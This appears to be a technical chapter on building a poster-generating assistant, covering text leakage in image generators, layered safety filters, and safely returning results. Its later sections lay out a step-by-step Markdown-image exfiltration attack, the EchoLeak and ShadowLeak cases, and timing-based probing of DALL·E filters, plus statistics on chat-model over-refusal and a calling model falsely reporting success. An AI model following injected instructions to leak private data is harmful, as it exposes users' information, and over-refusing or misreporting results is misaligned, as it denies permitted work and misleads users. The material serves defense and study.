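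Quotation marks only weakly separate quoted text from the rest of a prompt. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines what happens when a prompt asks for particular words to appear in a picture. One of its prompts describes a bus station with a sign that mentions a brown leather suitcase. The words belong on the sign, but the generator also drew a suitcase in the station. The researchers use the term "rendered-text semantic leakage" for cases where the meaning of the lettering affects the rest of the picture.

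The researchers tested it with 60 harmless goals. Half concerned details, such as adding a dog or exactly three umbrellas, and half concerned the whole picture, such as a watercolor style or cold blue night lighting. Each goal appeared only in the words the generator was supposed to write. They phrased these words as a description, a statement about the image and a command, and paired each version with one scene that suited the goal and one that suited it less. That made six requests per goal and 360 pictures per model.

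Before the automatic judge scored a picture, software found the lettering and blurred it, or covered it with a plain color if it was still legible, so that the judge couldn't read the answer from it. The study then used three measures.

Word recall is the share of the requested words that text-recognition software finds in the original picture. If it finds nine of ten words, recall is 0.9.

The normalized leakage score uses CLIP to compare the picture with the requested words, then subtracts the similarity that the scene would have produced anyway:

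$$\mathrm{NSL} = \mathrm{sim}(r, x) - \frac{\mathrm{sim}(r, x_1) + \mathrm{sim}(r, x_2)}{2}$$

Here $r$ is the requested lettering and $x$ is the picture with its lettering masked. The pictures $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from the same scene prompt, but one has a made-up word on the sign and the other has neutral text. If the similarities are 0.29, 0.21 and 0.23, the score is 0.29 − 0.22 = 0.07. A positive score means the lettering moved the rest of the picture towards its meaning.

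The goal score is easier to interpret. A vision-language model answers two questions, each on a scale from 0 to 1, about whether the goal, such as the dog, is visible outside the lettering. An average above 0.5 counts as leakage. When two of the researchers checked 1,440 pictures by hand, 97.4% of the cases this rule flagged were real, and it had caught 82.1% of the real cases. The rule therefore misses leakage more often than it flags leakage that isn't there.

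| Model | Word recall | Normalized leakage | Average goal score | Goals that leaked in at least one of six tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.556 | 0.078 | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.573 | 0.069 | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.737 | 0.061 | 0.379 | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 0.740 | 0.055 | 0.382 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.921 | 0.060 | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano-Banana-2 | 0.943 | 0.052 | 0.669 | 98.3% |

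The first four are open models built on diffusion transformers. Li and colleagues had to test OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano-Banana-2 without access to their internals, so those rows show that the products leak but are not evidence about diffusion.

The last column overstates the problem for one ordinary poster, because it counts even a single leak in six tries. The average score is a better guide to a typical request. The lettering in these tests also described things to draw, while a lecture title like "Annual Report on Drainage Policy" gives a generator much less to draw. But leakage was stronger when the words suited the scene, as a lecture title normally suits its poster.

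Rendering text more accurately does not prevent leakage. In the commercial systems' strong-leakage cases, the words that named the leaked content appeared correctly 92% of the time, so the generator both wrote the words and drew what they meant. The open models more often misspelled those words or left them out. The scenes themselves did not cause the leakage, since no matched picture without the target words had a goal score above 0.5.

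Li and colleagues looked for a cause inside FLUX.2, which turns each token of the prompt into 15,360 numbers. In partly denoised images, the content of the scene emerged before the letters were fully legible, so the meaning of the lettering was already shaping the scene.

The study's mitigation uses this timing by hiding selected numbers belonging to the quoted words during the first 20 denoising steps, then restoring them so the generator can finish the lettering. The study also found that harmful meaning placed in lettering can survive prompt rewriting and affect the picture. On the requests that tested this, the mitigation lowered the leakage rate from 97.5% to 65.0%.

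The fix also reduced word recall in harmless pictures, from 0.985 to 0.950 on one set and from 0.937 to 0.867 on another, where pictures contained several pieces of text. Overall agreement between picture and prompt barely changed. The fix is partial, was tested on one model, and requires access to the generator's internals, which the office does not have.

The poster program has a simpler option, which is to have the application add the lettering after the image is generated. If the generator were asked to write a lecture title such as "Houses Built on Sand", it might add houses and a beach to a poster about a flooded river.

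The arrangement is harder to use when the words have to look like part of the scene, as with a neon sign on a wet street. A designer can ask for a blank sign and add the words in an editing program. If the generator has to draw the words, someone should check the rest of the picture for objects mentioned only in the quoted text.

### When the request refers to an image that does not exist

A missing attachment can also lead to a picture that nobody asked for. In June 2026, the AI security company Mindgard reported this failure in ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express, ChatGPT made images when a request referred to an attached image that wasn't there. Many of the pictures were sexual, and the researchers obtained violent ones by altering the request.

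OpenAI acknowledged the report, investigated and added safeguards. It attributed part of the problem to requests that mention an attachment when there is none, and said it was working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing image. The published account does not establish how often the failure occurred or which component caused it.

Filters for harmful requests and pictures, covered in the next section, could have stopped the worst results. They would not have corrected the underlying error, because a harmless picture would have been wrong too. If the employee writes "put the attached logo in the corner" but forgets to attach the file, any generator can only invent a logo. The invented logo passes a safety filter and may look convincing enough to print.

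A plain diffusion model cannot report that an input picture is missing, and an image tool that treats input pictures as optional will accept a request without one. The calling model may not detect the omission either. Wu and colleagues had to instruct the language model in Visual ChatGPT not to make up filenames. The application can check which files exist, so it should confirm that every input a request refers to exists before generation starts.

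1. The calling model lists each input that the request mentions, including pictures from earlier in the conversation.
2. The application matches every item on the list to a stored file or record. It does not accept a filename merely because the model wrote one.
3. The application opens each item. An upload may be empty or damaged, and a web address may return a login screen instead of the lecture page.
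4. If anything is missing, the application sends no image request. It names the missing item and asks the user for it.

The first step is the weakest because the model may overlook a reference. As a backup, when there are no uploads, the application can search the user's message for phrases such as "attached" or "this photo". A false alarm results in one unnecessary question to the user.

The rule also covers the fields that the reader extracts. If the lecture page has moved and its old address shows only an error message, a reader that must return a title may make one up. *SPA* tells its reader to use an explicit failure value, where the format provides one, when the inputs don't contain the answer. The poster program has to recognize that value and stop, or the poster may have "NOT FOUND" as its heading.

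It is better for the assistant to ask for the missing logo file before generating the background, even though the application adds the logo later. The assistant needs the file to reserve the right empty space, since a wide logo needs a different space from a square one.

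## Placing safety checks before and after generation

Content policies cover matters such as sexual images, graphic violence and degrading pictures of real people. An invented logo that spoils a poster need not violate them. A system can enforce these policies at several points between the user's message and the finished picture. A prompt-layer check examines the request before an image exists, and an image-layer check examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

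A prompt-layer check can block a request before the system spends time and money generating an image, but it has to predict what the generator will draw. An image-layer check examines the finished image. Engineers judge both kinds by recall, the share of policy-violating items the check catches, and over-refusal, how often it blocks requests that the policy allows. They need both measures because a check that blocks everything has perfect recall but also refuses every allowed request.

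### Five places for a check

The calling model can refuse to write a prompt. Separate software can check the original request, the revised prompt, any reference images and the finished picture. OpenAI uses these safeguards differently in DALL·E 3 and ChatGPT Images 2.0.

| Place | DALL·E 3, October 2023 | ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling model | ChatGPT can refuse to write a prompt | The card lists no separate refusal layer for it |
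| Original request | Classifiers on the user's messages | Classifiers that refuse a request before it reaches the generator |
| Revised prompt | Blocklists, and rewriting that removes names and brands | A safety reasoning model reads all text entering the image tool |
| Reference images | None, because the generator accepted only text | The same safety model inspects them |
| Finished picture | Image classifiers | The same safety model inspects it |

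OpenAI did not say exactly where the DALL·E 3 blocklists ran, so their place in the table is inferred from the outside tests described below.

The older design combined five narrow tools, each with its own rules. In Images 2.0, one multimodal model runs the checks at the last three places. OpenAI trained this model to reason about its content policies, and it can apply the same policy to a sentence and a photograph, which a list of forbidden words cannot. But if the model misunderstands part of the policy, it may make the same mistake at all three places.

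### Refusal by the calling model

The calling model has the whole conversation, so it can recognize a harmful purpose that the prompt alone would not show. It can also explain a refusal and suggest another picture. But it may refuse too often, as OpenAI found when it tested GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025.

OpenAI tested its later checks, which block prompts and finished images, with and without refusals by the chat model. The tests used conversations from human red teamers (people who try to make a system fail), synthetic conversations written for the same purpose, and prompts reflecting real-world use across OpenAI's safety categories. OpenAI reported one score for avoiding unsafe output and another for avoiding refusals of acceptable requests, with 1 being perfect on each.

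| Test set | Avoiding unsafe output, without and with chat refusals | Avoiding over-refusal, without and with chat refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human red teaming | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 |

On the human red-teaming data, chat refusals cut unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. The safety gain was small partly because the later checks already stopped most unsafe pictures.

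Over-refusal rose much less in the real-world scenarios, from 0.4% to 0.7%. Red teamers often write requests close to the edge of the policy, where a cautious model is most likely to wrongly refuse an allowed one. Most users would rarely notice the extra refusals, but a war historian or a nursing teacher might meet them often. The scores are for a 2025 model under the policy of that time, so they don't show how much a current model over-refuses. They are still a reason to measure the later checks alone before adding chat refusals.

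### The original request and the revised prompt

OpenAI did not publish the full layout of DALL·E's filters, so Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, inferred it by sending thousands of requests and timing each refusal. A text check can refuse within seconds, while a check on the finished picture can't run until the picture has been generated.

Most DALL·E 3 refusals arrived within five seconds. A smaller group arrived at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common time for a successful picture, which suggests a check on the finished image. From these timings, earlier research and OpenAI's own system cards, the researchers mapped four filters:

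1. The language model that rewrites the prompt can refuse.
2. A text filter checks the revised prompt, possibly with a blocklist or a classifier.
3. A further filter may compare the encoded prompt with known harmful ones.
4. An image filter checks the finished picture.

The evidence for the order of the steps is stronger than the evidence for how each filter works. DALL·E 3 never refused a request in less than 1.07 seconds, whereas DALL·E 2, which had no rewriting step, could refuse one in 0.14 seconds. DALL·E 3 also sometimes refused a prompt and then accepted an identical one. Both findings fit a text filter that runs after rewriting, since rewriting takes time and its output varies from run to run.

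OpenAI's Moderation API is a public service that scores text for different kinds of harm. OpenAI named it as an example of the classifiers it applied to ChatGPT messages. When Villa and colleagues used DALL·E 3 through its developer interface, 19 prompts that the Moderation API flagged still produced pictures. This fits OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT and the developer interface sometimes had different safeguards.

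#### When rewriting softens the words

A rewriter can act as a safety filter without refusing anything, because a language model trained to avoid offensive text tends to choose milder words. Villa and colleagues measured this softening with the Moderation API's scores for 11 kinds of harm. They treated each prompt's scores as a vector and compared its length before and after rewriting:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\lVert M_R\rVert - \lVert M_O\rVert}{\lVert M_O\rVert} \times 100\%$$

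Here $M_O$ holds the scores of the original prompt and $M_R$ those of the revised prompt. The bars mean length, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Suppose a prompt has only two scores above zero, 0.3 and 0.4, and rewriting lowers them to 0.06 and 0.08. The length falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of −80%.

DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of the English test prompts. Rewriting lowered these prompts' harm scores by 64% on average, with a median reduction of 84%. But a lower score does not guarantee a milder picture. In one case, the user bluntly described a starving child with broken bones. The rewriter replaced this with a longer, more sympathetic description of a sad, malnourished child with visible fractures. The score fell by 98%, although the new prompt still described a hungry, injured child.

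A filter that reads only the revised prompt may underestimate how distressing the picture will be, while one that reads only the original request misses anything the calling model made up or added from a source such as a web page or calendar. An engineer should check both texts, and the check on the revised prompt has to read the exact string that the generator will receive, including any words meant to appear in the picture.

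#### When the filter and the generator read a prompt differently

Even a filter that reads the right string can misjudge it if the generator interprets the words differently. Villa and colleagues found that DALL·E 3's language model understood the word "not" while the image generator tended to ignore it. They attributed the problem to the text encoder, which they believed was based on CLIP. In an open version of CLIP, two prompts that differed only in the word "not" had a similarity of 95.64%.

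The researchers suspect that CLIP's training is the cause. Captions describe what a picture shows and seldom list what it lacks, so they do little to teach the encoder negation. As a result, the generator can draw something even when the language model checking the prompt has correctly recognized that the prompt excludes it.

This problem can also affect harmless requests. The prompt for the lecture poster ends with "no people, lettering or logos", and a generator that handles negation poorly might add all three. Newer generators such as Qwen-Image use a language model as the text encoder and may handle negation better, but the DALL·E tests didn't cover them. The assistant can rely less on negation by describing the empty areas as plain space, though someone still has to check the picture for people.

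### Reference images

A prompt and a photograph can each be harmless but break the policy when combined. "Put him in a prison uniform" may be fine for a cartoon character but degrading for the lecture's speaker. A check that examines the text and the photograph separately could approve both. OpenAI says Images 2.5 therefore added a combined analysis of input images and prompts.

Reference images also need checks for content that is unacceptable whatever the prompt. For example, OpenAI scanned GPT-4o uploads for child sexual abuse material by matching them against known files, and also used a classifier because matching can't detect new images.

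OpenAI's published figures for a less severe decision show how a cautious threshold affects ordinary users. At launch, OpenAI did not allow GPT-4o to edit realistic photographs of children, so another classifier had to decide whether an upload showed a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. OpenAI tested this classifier on nearly 4,000 images and tuned it to label borderline cases as children.

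The classifier correctly labeled 97% of the realistic children but only 77.6% of the realistic adults. About one in five images that it labeled as a realistic child belonged in another group. ChatGPT could therefore refuse to edit a young-looking adult's photograph of herself. OpenAI accepted these errors because missing a child would be worse. If an office assistant's provider applies such a check, the assistant should tell the employee that the photograph caused the refusal, since rewording the request would not help.

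### The finished picture

DALL·E 3 needed a check on its generated images for two reasons. People could describe forbidden content in harmless-sounding words, which OpenAI said prompt classifiers could not handle alone. The generator could also produce suggestive pictures that nobody had requested, as an early version sometimes did when asked for someone enjoying a picnic in a park.

OpenAI's work on its classifier for sexual images shows how easily such a check can learn the wrong thing. The researchers first labeled a training picture unsafe if a text filter flagged its prompt. But flagged prompts often produced harmless pictures, so many of the labels were wrong. The researchers then corrected the labels using a Microsoft service that scores the images themselves, and checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose the cutoff.

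Some pictures were also difficult to classify because they were harmless apart from one small area. To teach the classifier to find such areas, OpenAI replaced a region covering 20% of a harmless picture with an offensive picture. It also made copies with a second harmless picture in the same place, because the classifier might otherwise have learned to detect pasted rectangles instead of their content.

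| Version of the classifier | Violations caught in a general test set | Violations caught among 64 hard images | Harmless images flagged in a separate test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels taken mainly from prompts | 73.5% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
| Better training settings | 83.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Corrected labels | 89.8% | 37.5% | 9.6% |
| More corrected data | 92.5% | 48.4% | 10.6% |
| Pasted examples added | 92.5% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
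| Three crops examined per picture | 93.9% | 78.1% | 10.4% |

The first version of the classifier caught one of the 64 hard images, many of which had only a small offensive area, and the last version caught 50. The pasted examples made no difference on the general test set, so that test alone would not have shown their benefit. The classifier had examined only the center of each picture until OpenAI had it examine both ends of non-square pictures as well, which produced the final gain. The false alarm rate remained high, at about one in ten harmless images in that test.

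When the DALL·E 3 classifier flagged a picture, the system could send the prompt back to the generator instead of discarding the request, using a special setting that let the classifier steer the denoising steps away from sexual content. With this method, suggestive pictures appeared for 0.7% of a set of prompts chosen because they might produce such pictures unintentionally. The method requires control of the denoising loop, so a customer of a hosted generator can only try again with a new prompt or new starting noise.

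A picture can also be harmful because of what it explains, and a check that looks only for nudity and gore would miss a dangerous diagram. Before launching Images 2.0, OpenAI tried to make it produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances. A bioweapons expert judged a limited number of them accurate enough to potentially help. In response, OpenAI wrote a biological safety policy for images and tested its safety model on 772 images in this category. OpenAI reports that the model performed comparably to its text filters, but doesn't give the figures.

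### What each layer caught in Images 2.0

OpenAI tested the prompt and image safety layers of Images 2.0 on prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. It generated the images, had an automatic grader judge each one ten times, and counted an image as a violation if the consensus was that it broke the policy. It then recorded whether each layer would have caught it.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
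| --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations | 685 (22.0% of images) | 464 (6.7% of images) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3% of violations) | 357 (76.9% of violations) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
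| Safe output | 3,085 (99.1% of images) | 6,886 (99.2% of images) |

In instant mode, the image layer missed 87 violations and the prompt layer missed 156. If the two layers made their mistakes independently, the expected number missed by both would be

$$685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

The actual number was 27, so the layers seem to share some blind spots. The prompt layer caught 78% of the violations that the image layer also caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed, where the system most needed it. A gap of seven images is at the edge of what chance could produce, so this evidence is only suggestive. In thinking mode, the same calculation predicts 56 joint misses, close to the actual 58.

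Multiplying the two miss rates can understate the system's risk. In instant mode, the product is 2.9% of violations, but the two layers together missed 3.9%. Two checks that learned from similar examples, or that follow the same written policy, can fail on the same pictures.

#### Why recall fell while safe output did not

Combined recall was 96.1% in instant mode and only 87.5% in thinking mode, yet the share of safe output was almost the same. Recall counts only the violating images, while safe output counts every image. The share of unsafe output equals the share of images that violate the policy multiplied by the share of those that both layers miss:

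- Instant mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

Thinking mode produced far fewer violations because it was trained to make adversarial requests safe. Its recall was probably lower because this training removes the easy cases. When the model recognizes a blatant request and makes it safe, the checks have no violation to catch, so a larger share of the remaining violations comes from requests that look harmless. The fall in the prompt layer's recall, from 77.2% to 47.8%, fits this explanation, but OpenAI did not test it directly.

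The table below gives the number of violating images that would reach users per 1,000 attempts with these adversarial prompts, to show what each layer contributes.

| Checks in use | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 220 | 67 |
| Prompt layer only | 50 | 35 |
| Image layer only | 28 | 15 |
| Both | 8.7 | 8.4 |

In both modes, the image check alone prevents more harm than the prompt check alone, and adding the prompt check removes a large part of the remaining harm. Without an image check, thinking mode would let through 35 violations per 1,000 attempts, so its tendency to make requests safe does not replace checking the image.

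A team that watched only recall would conclude that thinking mode is less safe, but one that watched only safe output might not notice that the checks catch a smaller share of the violations that reach them. The lower recall matters if an update weakens the model's ability to make requests safe. If the violation rate in thinking mode rose to 22% and recall stayed at 87.5%, unsafe output would rise from 0.8% to about 2.8%. Recall might recover somewhat, because violations that are easy to catch would return.

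OpenAI wrote the prompts to cause violations, so 0.9% does not estimate how often ordinary users see a forbidden picture. The thinking-mode total includes repeated runs of the same 3,112 prompts, so a few prompts that got past the checks repeatedly could account for many of the 58 misses. Any violation that the grader failed to recognize counts as safe output. Blocked pictures also count as safe, so the 99% figures don't show whether users got something useful, and the card gives no over-refusal rate.

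These figures are also for the April 2026 version. Its latest successor, Images 2.6, launched on November 4, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026).

### Rewriting towards a safer prompt, then checking the picture

OpenAI's thinking mode is trained to make requests safer. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) also makes requests safer, but it uses an ordinary diffusion model without further training. A language model searches for a safer prompt close in meaning to the original, and a vision-language model then checks the picture.

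Lee and colleagues begin with a simple bound on what any such method can achieve. They give every picture an unsafety score between 0 and 1. For a given prompt $c$, let $u(G^* \mid c)$ be the average score of pictures from the original generator and $u(G \mid c)$ the average after some safety measure. Then

$$u(G \mid c) \ge u(G^* \mid c) - \mathrm{TV}$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems assign to any set of pictures. If a prompt's average score is 0.60 and the target is 0.05, the measure has to change the distribution of its pictures by at least 0.55 in TV. A prompt that averages 0.03 needs no change. Any method that makes a risky prompt safe must change the resulting pictures, but a good method can leave harmless prompts alone.

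SPOT handles a request as follows:

1. A language model proposes 16 rewrites of the prompt.
2. The same model estimates how unsafe each candidate is. SPOT keeps the candidate with the lowest cost and repeats the search for up to three rounds, stopping early if the estimate reaches the target.
3. The diffusion model makes a picture from the chosen prompt.
4. A vision-language model trained for safety scores the picture. If the score is 0.05 or lower, SPOT accepts the picture. Otherwise it starts again from the original prompt, up to a fixed number of attempts.

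With the default settings, the cost of a candidate $c'$ is

$$J = d(c, c') + 20\,\max\{\hat{u}(c') - 0.05,\ 0\}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the candidate's meaning is from the original prompt's, and $\hat{u}$ is the language model's estimate of how unsafe the candidate is. The made-up values below show how the two terms combine.

| Candidate | Distance from original | Estimated unsafety | Cost |
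| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 0 | 0.60 | 11.0 |
| Light edit | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| Fuller edit | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Different scene | 1.20 | 0.01 | 1.20 |

SPOT chooses the fuller edit because the light edit is still too risky and the different scene gives up more of the request than necessary. If the original prompt had an estimated unsafety of 0.02, its cost would be zero and SPOT would leave it unchanged.

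Lee and colleagues tested SPOT with three diffusion models on three sets of unsafe prompts. Two automatic detectors checked the pictures, and a picture counted as inappropriate if either flagged it.

| Diffusion model | CoProV2 prompts | I2P prompts | Unsafe Diffusion prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 4% | 36% → 6% | 52% → 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 5% | 35% → 6% | 55% → 4% |
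| Stable Diffusion XL | 49% → 3% | 31% → 4% | 47% → 2% |

At baseline, the detectors flagged only about a third to a half of the pictures, even though the test sets consist of unsafe prompts. The detectors may have missed some violations, but the result agrees with OpenAI's experience that a flagged prompt often leads to a harmless picture. Refusing every flagged prompt would block many pictures that an image-layer check would allow.

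SPOT also left 97.7% of 3,000 harmless captions of everyday scenes unchanged, compared with 92.4%, 54.9% and 25.9% for three other rewriting methods. Against four kinds of prompt designed to get past safety measures, its rate of inappropriate pictures rose from 4% to at most 6%. SPOT took 0.38 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on data-center hardware, while a version that used the image check throughout the search took 1.93 seconds.

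However, its definition of safe is very narrow. The rewriting instructions require a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even if this changes the mood the user wanted. The image check similarly tests whether a picture would suit a toddler's picture book. A request for a solemn war memorial or a flood-damaged street could produce a picture of a sunny park. Captions of everyday scenes don't test this conflict, so the 97.7% figure is weak evidence of how well the system handles lawful requests with a dark subject. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the meaning may be impossible when the unsafe content is the point of the request.

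For 3.6% of prompts, no attempt passed SPOT's check, and the method returned the last rejected picture anyway. A system that adopts this design should return no picture in that case. It should also tell the user when it rewrites a prompt for safety, as it should when it removes a name.

### What a refusal should reveal

A refusal can help an honest user correct a request, but the same details can help an attacker learn how the checks work. Villa and colleagues propose six countermeasures, most of which limit what outsiders can learn:

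- **Matched delays.** After a refusal, the system picks a waiting time at random from the response times of successful requests. Purely random delays would not be enough, because a late check would still have a longer minimum time than an early one.
- **Removal of the revised prompt.** The software deletes the text from the calling model's context once the generator has used it, and restores it only when the user asks for a variation.
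- **Translation before checking.** Filters cover some languages poorly, so the system first translates the request into a language that they handle well.
- **A memory for refusals.** The system stores a refused prompt and rejects it immediately if it returns. Each entry expires, so that a false alarm doesn't become permanent.
- **Less data for the client.** ChatGPT's web interface was sending the revised prompt and the stage of rejection to the user's browser without displaying them. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report.
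- **The same checks on every model.** Out of 84 test prompts, DALL·E 2 accepted 11 that DALL·E 3 refused, and DALL·E 3 accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 refused. Some of this difference may be random, since DALL·E 3 did not always give the same answer twice.

Translation, shared checks and a record of refusals inconvenience honest users little, although a translation error could cause a wrong decision. Matched delays make people wait as long for a refusal as for a picture. Removing the revised prompt is the worst for honest users, because it brings back the drawbacks of silent rewriting.

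OpenAI's current developer interface reveals more about refusals than these proposals would allow. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer quotes a GPT-Image-2 error that lists the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", and complains that the interface repeatedly refuses requests that ChatGPT accepts. One complaint can't show how common this is. Knowing the stage is useful because a block at output means the system made a picture and then rejected it, so the same request might succeed on a second attempt. A block at the input stage would point to the prompt or a reference image.

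The office assistant serves known employees, so it can explain its refusals. It should show whether the problem was the request, the photograph or the picture, and name the general category. It does not need to reveal scores, word lists or the text of the safety instructions.

### Checks for the lecture poster

The prompt-layer check is easy for the poster program because its prompt consists only of values from a short form and one of 50 fixed descriptions. Ordinary software can reject anything else. The image provider then applies its own checks to the prompt and the generated image of the flooded river.

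Those checks don't cover the finished poster, because the application adds the title, the speaker's photograph and the sponsor's logo after the picture comes back. Any of these additions can make the poster harmful, even if the background is not. If a vandal has replaced the lecture title with an insult, the poster will show it beside the speaker's face, even though the provider approved everything it received.

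The office therefore needs an image-layer check on the whole assembled poster, including the corners, at the size people will read it. If the check flags something, the application can test the background, the photograph and the lettering separately to find the cause. The application should generate another picture if the background is flagged. It should send a flagged title to the employee, along with the source of the text, because a new picture of the river would not remove the insult.

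## Returning the image to the conversation

Once the poster has passed its checks, the application has to display it, and the calling model has to write a message to the employee about the result. Both steps can go wrong even if the picture is fine. A chat window can send private data to an outsider while loading an image, and a calling model can write that a poster is ready when none exists.

### What the result should contain

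An image service can return either the image file itself, as bytes, or a URL for downloading it. OpenAI has a field for each, and its GPT Image models return bytes by default. xAI's software library returns decoded bytes that users can save directly. The gateway OpenRouter has a `result` field that may hold either base64 text or a URL, so the application must check which it received.

A record can have the status `completed` but contain no image, as OpenRouter's sample record does. Several of OpenAI's sample programs stop with an error if the image is missing, and the office's application should do the same. It should also open the file to check that the image is readable.

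The application can then save the picture and give the calling model only what it needs.

| Part of the result | What the application stores | What the calling model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture | The file, on the office's own server | An identifier, such as `poster_41` |
| Status | The provider's status, error code and request number | One of three words: completed, blocked or failed |
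| Revised prompt | The exact text | The text, if an edit requires it |
| Inspection | The questions and answers | The answers |
| Provenance data | The original file and the result of any check | A short summary, if the employee asks |

An identifier is enough for most follow-up requests. OpenAI's image tool, for example, lets a later edit request refer to an earlier picture by its ID. If the employee asks for a larger river, the calling model can give the stored background's ID without receiving the file again.

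OpenAI can also send up to three partial pictures while it works on the final one. The system card for Images 2.5 mentions a check on the final picture but none on partial ones. An application that displays partial pictures might show something the final check would reject, so the office should leave this feature off.

### Treating the result as data

A tool result can carry instructions that the calling model might follow. A revised prompt may repeat text from a web page, an error message comes from another company's server, and text inside an image can act as an instruction. None of this text should be able to start another tool call or change the task.

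The application can enforce much of this with ordinary code. It accepts only the three status words, creates the identifiers itself and discards fields it doesn't recognize. If the employee asks for the revised prompt, the application displays it as plain text, because formatting can make a chat window contact an outside server.

### How loading a picture can leak data

Many chat windows format a model's reply with Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. An image in Markdown includes the picture's address. When the reply appears, the window requests the picture from the server at that address, which can record the request. If the address contains private text, the server's owner receives that text even if no picture comes back.

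For the lecture poster, such an attack could work like this:

1. Hidden text on the lecture page tells the calling model to include an image in its reply and to put the reader's appointments in the image's address.
2. The calling model, which can read the calendar, writes the address.
3. The chat window tries to load the image as soon as the reply appears.
4. The outsider reads the appointments in the server's log.

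The employee doesn't have to click anything and may see only a broken image. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists this among the data theft methods demonstrated against several assistants. The attack needs only a window that loads images, not an image generator. A text-only assistant can turn images off, but a poster tool has to display them.

### EchoLeak

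The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider sent an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about work, it could retrieve that email together with internal documents. Its reply then included an image address containing confidential information, which the chat window loaded automatically.

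Three defenses failed. A classifier did not recognize the email as an attack, and a filter for outside links missed one way of writing them. The window could load images only from a list of permitted sites, but one of these, a Microsoft service, would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the window's request on to the attacker.

Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on June 11. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, a fix was reportedly ready in April, but engineers found more vulnerabilities in May that delayed it. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that customers were unaffected and had nothing to install, and that it was adding more layers of defense.

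Microsoft rated the leak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The leak worked in controlled research, and Microsoft reported no known attack on a customer.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. This probably overstates how new it was, since Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes such leaks to a combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. The poster assistant needs the private calendar and the lecture page, which could contain malicious text, so the office has to block any way to send data out.

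### Stopping the leak

Microsoft assumes that some injected instructions will get past its detectors, so it also blocks known ways of sending data out. It prefers fixed rules where possible, and the office can use three such rules.

1. **Host images internally.** If the provider returns an address instead of bytes, the office's server downloads the picture once from the provider's known site. The chat window loads only the office's copy.
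2. **Restrict permitted addresses.** A browser setting called a content security policy lists the sites from which a page may load images. The office's list should contain only its own image store, and the store must not fetch an address that someone supplies in a request.
3. **Never let a model compose an address that loads automatically.** The application removes every image from the model's formatted text. The model can return only an identifier, and the application checks that it belongs to this conversation before building the address itself.

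The third rule protects the office even if the first two have gaps. The calling model can still choose which stored picture to show, but it can't add an appointment to the address. Only the office's server receives the request.

Clickable links need to be handled separately because they can leak the same data when someone follows them. The poster tool doesn't need clickable links in its replies, so it can display URLs as plain text.

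SVG files also need care because the format, which describes a picture as shapes in text, can include scripts or references to outside files. OpenAI says its SVG output contains neither. An office that accepts SVGs from other providers should convert them to pixels on an isolated server before displaying them.

These rules cover only requests from the chat window. In a related attack called ShadowLeak, a malicious email led ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to visit an address containing data from the user's inbox. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the request came from the service itself, so the user's browser might show no trace of it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The poster program therefore has to limit its server's outgoing connections as well as the browser's.

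### Describing and checking the picture

A calling model that has only sent a prompt has its own request in context, but not the resulting image. If the prompt specified a poster of a river with no people, the model may describe the poster as showing an empty river even though the image has three people standing on the bank.

The same habit can lead the calling model to report success when the image request was refused. In OpenAI's adversarial tests of the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, 21.9% of prompts were blocked and produced no picture. Ordinary users should see far fewer blocks, but every assistant needs to handle them correctly. The application should display the status itself instead of relying on the calling model to report it.

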